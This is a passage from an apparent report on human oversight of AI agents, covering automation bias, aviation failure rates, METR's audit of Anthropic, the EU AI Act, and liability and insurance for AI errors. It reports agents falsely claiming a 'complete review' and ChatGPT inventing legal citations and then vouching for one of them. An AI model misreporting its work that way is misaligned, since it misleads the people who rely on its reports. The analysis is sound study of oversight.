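Most of these remedies need a person who is alert and knows the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make people less alert and less skilled. Users have to pursue a goal while judging a stream of actions that is too long and fast to follow, so they get tired and start approving requests without much thought. They also lose practice, as Bainbridge's operators did, and beginners may never acquire the skills.

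They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve any report that reads smoothly and sounds confident, training will reward such reports. These will make careful review even less likely.

The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others. Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands as a session went on, which supports the claim about fatigue. For lasting damage to skills, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts, and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that an engineer who supervises agents for two years gets worse at supervising them, so the feedback loop is still a prediction.

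One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They accept that better tools would help, but argue that no interface can fix the problem when a company gives the job of reviewing an agent's work to someone who lacks the expertise or who benefits from approving it.

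Their remedies therefore include rest breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI and separate reviewers who gain nothing from approval. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, much as Anthropic did with permission requests, to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff. No one has tested the full programme on people supervising agents.

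A common reply is that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, but don't need to approve every step. If 0.8% of an agent's 2,000 actions are irreversible, the share Anthropic found in its records, a person could review all 16 in 16 minutes, at one minute each. Approving every action took five hours in the earlier example. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need it, so this reply is compatible with much of what they propose.

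But the power to intervene is only useful to someone who notices the problem in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should judge oversight by whether people detect problems, intervene well and recover from the damage, not by whether an approval button exists. If an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, it is just notifying the person, who can no longer stop it. In the payments review, the agent only reads code and writes a report, so it may take no irreversible action. A competent second reviewer would help most at the manager's launch, which is the irreversible step.

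### An objection to calibration as the goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to making calibrated trust the general goal of AI-assisted decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly identifies the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker was justified in trusting the AI's answer but might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

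Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, where they don't. They argue that calibration works for small-world problems because there is a correct answer to compare with the AI's. In a large-world problem there may be no such answer, and using the AI may change what the person wants. People can also handle uncertainty without delegating to an AI, such as by following a rule or proceeding in small steps. An experiment that measures only whether people accept a recommendation can't show that they should have been asking a different question.

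The limit described in this objection is real. "Does this code ever charge a customer twice?" has a right answer, but "Should we launch this month?" also depends on how much risk the company wants to take and what its competitors might do. An agent that reports "ready" can present a judgment about the launch as if it were a finding about the code. A manager with perfectly calibrated trust in the agent's code reviews could still make a bad launch decision.

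The hiker example is a weaker objection to calibrating trust than it seems. Trusting an AI to find the shortest path is different from trusting it to find the safest one, a difference that Lee and See's idea of functional specificity already covers. Benk and Sokol call the question of which path will avoid a head injury ill-specified or unanswerable, but records of past accidents could at least help estimate the risk on each path.

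They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and that trust still matters elsewhere. They propose that people and AI systems work out the goals, options and uncertainties together, but they don't test this or offer a way to measure whether it improves decisions. Large-world decisions still depend on answers to smaller factual questions, such as whether the agent read every file. Someone who trusts a false answer to one of these questions can launch faulty software even if they reason well about everything else.

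## Laws, professional rules and outside checks

The remedies in the previous section work only if a person or company chooses to use them. Laws and professional rules also apply to people who would not have chosen to be careful. For the payments review, a government could address the agent's reliability by requiring it to meet a tested failure rate, and what people know about it by barring its seller from calling it a replacement for human reviewers. It could also limit how much people delegate by requiring a qualified person to approve the launch, and settle who pays for errors by making someone compensate customers whom the software charges twice.

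### Permitted failure rates in aviation

Aviation regulators decide how often an aircraft system may fail by asking how much harm the failure would do. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes, uses roughly these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
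| Major | Much smaller safety margins, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from past records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with system failures causing about a tenth of them. They wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, leaving one per billion flight hours for each. The rules also forbid designs in which any single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

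Engineers can't show by testing that software fails less than once in a billion hours, so regulators instead require more rigorous development when a failure would be more severe. At the strictest level, engineers must trace every line of code to a requirement, and people who didn't write the code must verify much of it.

Fatal accidents per flight have fallen greatly since the early decades of jet travel. Pilot training, engines and air traffic control improved over the same years, so the decline is better evidence for the whole system of aviation safety than for this table.

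The method also depends on rating the severity of each failure correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor's readings. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. After two crashes killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested whether pilots would do this amid the many alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at once. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, so the untested assumption about pilots helped justify a less reliable design.

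To regulate AI agents this way, a regulator would first need a unit of exposure. Flight hours are roughly comparable across aircraft, but an agent may do a day's human work in one hour and almost nothing in the next. Completed tasks or irreversible actions would be better units than hours. If a company's agents handle 10,000 payment jobs a year and it will accept one ruinous error per century, the acceptable rate is one in a million jobs. If the company identifies ten kinds of ruinous error and divides that rate equally among them, the limit for each kind is one in 10 million jobs.

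No practical test of the agent could show that rate. But if the agent makes a particular error once in 1,000 jobs, and a separate spending cap fails to stop that error once in 10,000 times, together they meet the target, provided the two failures are independent. Testers could check the cap by running about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is easy because the cap is only a few lines of ordinary code. Simple programs can't catch some errors, such as a false "ready" verdict, so for those the company would have to limit what happens after the verdict.

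The regulator would also need a fixed product to approve. An aircraft maker has to seek approval for a significant design change, while an AI developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The regulator would need reports of failures in use as well, because the list of ten ruinous errors will be incomplete. Aviation compiled its list from decades of accident investigations.

### Misleading names for driving systems

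A California law that took effect in 2023 bars carmakers from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car can drive itself. In 2022, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had accused Tesla, under older advertising rules, of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both systems needed a driver to watch the road. Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers had to stay attentive.

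In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales. In February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend sales and that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Tesla had also added "(Supervised)" to the name of its more advanced system. The company sued to have the finding reversed.

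There is good evidence that a system's name affects what drivers expect of it. In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked about 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe with systems they knew only by name. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, while no more than 33% did for any of the four other names. This isolates the effect of the name better than the survey of regular users described earlier, because those users also drove different cars. However, some of Teoh's respondents would have recognised "Autopilot" as Tesla's.

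The case also shows the limits of this approach. It took more than three years, during which Tesla kept selling cars, and a new name doesn't immediately change what existing owners believe. Researchers would need to compare how new owners supervise the system before and after the name change to find out whether it made trust more accurate. An agent's seller could also obey a similar rule and still leave users misinformed, because the agent itself can mislead them long after any advertisement, as it did with the "complete review" in Smyth and colleagues' tests.

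### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company can describe its system honestly without having measured what buyers need to know, and buyers can't easily tell whether it has. An outside assessor can help with both problems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic calls this access "employee-like" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also reports that the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

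METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, METR found growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

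Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the rest of its evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing.

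There are reasons to give METR some of that trust. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it has disagreed with the company in public. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, but wrote that the report did not adequately support it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

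But METR needs Anthropic's permission to come back. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. A financial auditor can lose a client too, but listed companies must hire some auditor, whereas no company had to let METR in.

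Cotra (2026) had argued for more openness that September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing for herself and not for METR, her employer. She objects to evaluators publishing only verdicts. Companies' safety claims are often too vague to confirm or refute, she writes, so outsiders should produce and publish evidence that other scientists can interpret for themselves. That would also make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator, because others could judge the quality of the work. She accepts that confidentiality and limited staff make complete openness impossible. Anthropic replies that some details could help malicious actors or competitors, and that giving evaluators deep access is the best alternative.

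The trade-off is easier for the kind of reliability that matters to the manager. METR studied how Anthropic develops models, and some of that evidence is trade secrets. An assessor measuring how often an agent falsely reports a complete code review could publish the tasks, the logs and the failure rate without revealing how the model was trained. Smyth and colleagues measured this rate without inside access. The manager can't use METR's assessment to decide whether to launch, because a model may improve twice as fast as before and still be right only 90% of the time on payments software.

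### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest requirements for permitted systems to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan, and controlling safety in transport. The category depends on the use, not on how much work is delegated at once. An agent that ranks two CVs could fall under these rules, while one that reviews forty thousand lines of a small firm's payments code probably would not.

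The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. It is unusual in naming automation bias. Overseers must be able to stay alert to their own "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

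None of these rules applied to high-risk systems in December 2026. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline of the law, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still developing the others.

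Many existing systems will have longer to comply. According to the compliance company Modulos, a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed this problem.

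When Article 14 does apply, the duty about automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and so neglects other causes of bias, such as the work setting, and that authorities will find the awareness requirement hard to enforce. Peters and Scharlau's experiment supports the concern, because telling people to stay sceptical barely reduced their over-reliance. An employer could easily show that its staff had attended a course on automation bias, but to show that they catch errors, it would have to plant some and count how many the staff caught.

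### US rules for high-impact government AI

In the United States, the main rule on federal agencies' own use of AI is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. The label applies even if an employee signs off on each decision.

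Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects in writing. It must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them in writing.

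These duties cover several of the failures in the earlier cases. Testing on real contracts would have exposed the $34 million values that the Department of Veterans Affairs' tool invented, and a working appeal process would have helped the people whom Robodebt wrongly accused. But the memorandum sets no maximum failure rate, so an agency could test a system, record that it is wrong 15% of the time, and decide that this rate is acceptable. The definition is also open to interpretation. The department said that its employees decided which contracts to cancel, and an official who believed that could conclude that the tool's flags were not a "principal basis" for those decisions.

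### Lawyers and invented citations

Professional bodies can adjust how much checking they require to suit the task more easily than a general law can. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers that the right amount of independent verification depends on the AI tool and what they use it for. A lawyer who asks for speech ideas may need to verify almost nothing, while a lawyer who files a brief with a court is responsible for everything in it.

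Courts enforce lawyers' responsibility for work they do with AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

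Penalties have since grown. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed official ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. He had found the authorities they cited persuasive enough to look up, then discovered that some didn't exist. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not deterring people, because there were so many earlier cases to cite.

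By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded several hundred court decisions about material invented by AI. The rising number of cases doesn't necessarily mean that AI-assisted filings contain this error more often. Far more lawyers were using AI by 2025, and if the number of AI-assisted filings grew faster than the number of cases, the error rate per filing could have fallen. Opponents and judges also know to look for invented citations now, so they find more of them.

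Small fines may still be too weak on their own. Suppose an AI-written brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented citation, and someone notices 30% of the time. A $5,000 fine then costs a careless lawyer $150 per brief on average. Checking 20 citations at five minutes each takes 100 minutes, which costs $500 at $300 an hour. A $31,000 fine would cost $930 per brief on average, which is more than the cost of checking. Most lawyers also have other reasons to check, because they want to win and fear for their reputation.

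This is also one of the easiest things to check, because anyone with a legal database can see whether a case exists. A fine gives people a reason to make a check they are able to make. It would not help the manager, who already stands to lose $100,000 from a wrong verdict but can't read the code.

### Paying for other people's losses

Courts can also make a company pay for what its AI system tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. A Canadian tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, rejected the argument and awarded the passenger a total of about C$800. Such a rule moves the loss to the party that chose the system and can test it. The Post Office avoided that loss by making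 postmasters pay for Horizon's errors.

A court can divide a loss among the parties that contributed to it. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman while its driver was reaching for his phone. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which owed about $243 million including punitive damages. Although the driver had agreed to pay attention, the verdict gave Tesla a reason to design for inattentive drivers.

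European law will soon make some of these claims easier. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless, and courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. The directive mainly covers death, injury and damage to private property or data. A company that lost money because of a faulty code review would have to rely on its contract with the agent's seller, and that contract may limit the seller's liability.

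### Insurance

If an insurer has tested an agent, a manager can use the price of cover to judge whether the agent is worth using, without reading any code. Suppose an insurer covers the $100,000 loss from a wrong payments review and charges the expected loss plus 30% for its own costs and profit. If it finds that the agent is right 99% of the time, the premium is $1,300, and the manager still gains $3,650 on average. If the agent is right only 95% of the time, the premium is $6,500, which is more than a correct review is worth.

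In 2025 the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering insurance against losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Other insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

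One reason for caution is that many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. On average, it will pay ten claims a year, or $1 million, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, it will almost never see more than 20 claims in a year. If they all come from one faulty update, it has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $100 million.

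Insurance can also make managers less careful, since they have less reason to pay for a second reviewer when someone else bears the loss. Insurers can respond by requiring checks, but the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to reduce risk. An insurer that spends money learning how to prevent losses can't easily stop competitors from copying what it learns. There is no published evidence yet that AI insurance makes agents more reliable or their users more careful.

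### When oversight rules protect a bad system

Article 14 and the US memorandum both rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement.

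Green cites evidence that people defer to wrong advice from algorithms, reject right advice, and can't reliably tell how accurate an algorithm is. Green argues that a rule that depends on human oversight therefore doesn't prevent the errors it was meant to prevent. The rule still makes the system look safe, so an agency can adopt an algorithm it could not have defended without that oversight. When the system then harms someone, the agency and the seller can blame the employee who approved the decision.

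The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Her idea fits the first death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving test car, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber, which ran the car, was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had plainly failed to do her job, but federal investigators also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that predictably sets in when someone watches a car drive itself for hours.

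Green would put the burden of proof on institutions. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could use the system. Under this rule, someone would have had to test Boeing's assumption about pilots and the claim that staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs could catch a bad list of contracts.

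One reply is that human oversight sometimes works. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Some scores were wrong because of a technical fault. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores. They also had other information, including the caller's account and the family's records. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people add most when they are good at the task themselves. It is also compatible with Green's proposal, since an agency with results like these could meet his test.

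Later evidence is less encouraging. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The decisions weren't real, but hiring and lending are high-risk uses under the AI Act. Similarly, testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's test involving AI agents.

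Courts may also hold companies responsible for automated systems that a person nominally oversees. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it, even though the bank makes the final choice. Tesla likewise bore part of the blame in the Florida verdict, even though the driver was supposed to be watching.

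These cases weaken Green's claim about blame more than his claim about legitimacy. He has strong evidence that people oversee algorithms badly, but his claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems is an inference. Testing it would mean comparing what agencies adopt with and without such a rule. Without the rule, some agencies would drop a weak system and others would run it with nobody watching. Robodebt shows the risk of running a system unwatched, because the agency removed its human investigators and sent out far more false debts.

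### The dispute over giving AI power to decide

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should ever hand to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. Supporters of this view compare it to driving, arguing that people should drive much less or not at all if statistics show that autonomous cars are safer.

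Mills connected the view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She also reported that he expects people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

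Amodei rejected the report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He said neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He also said the report confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting.

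Others took positions without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

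Nobody in this dispute publicly proposed that AI should govern, though the companies all sell agents that take over larger tasks and all have reason to reassure the public. The remaining disagreement is about where completing a task ends and governing begins. It is hard to settle because the driving comparison combines a question about reliability with one about who has the right to decide.

Insurance claims can help measure how reliable autonomous cars are, but reliability alone can't settle whether a city should ban people from driving. Residents might accept some extra crashes to keep the choice to drive, and a lower crash rate for autonomous cars wouldn't prove them wrong. Similarly, if a hospital has an AI system allocate scarce beds, doctors can test how well it predicts which patients will survive, but no test can establish how much weight a patient's age should get.

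Having the right to decide is also separate from being reliable. Robodebt's calculation was wrong for many people, but even a perfect calculation would not have given the agency legal authority to collect debts in a way that Parliament hadn't approved. Similarly, the manager has the authority to launch the payments software even though they can't judge whether it is ready. An agent wouldn't gain that authority even if it could judge the software's readiness perfectly.

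Better reliability does affect the right to decide in one way, because refusing to let a more reliable AI system decide leads to more harm. If a system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, people who keep the decision for themselves owe an explanation to those who die. Amodei's critics have to accept such harm in some cases, and so does Amodei, since he would keep people in charge of some decisions that AI would make better.

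The break-even formula from earlier in the report has the same division. Researchers can measure the chance of success, p, but the gain and the loss, G and L, depend on whose gains and losses count. The manager set L at $100,000 by adding up what a failure would cost the company. A customer whose rent money went to a stranger might set it higher, and making the agent more accurate would not settle which of them is right.
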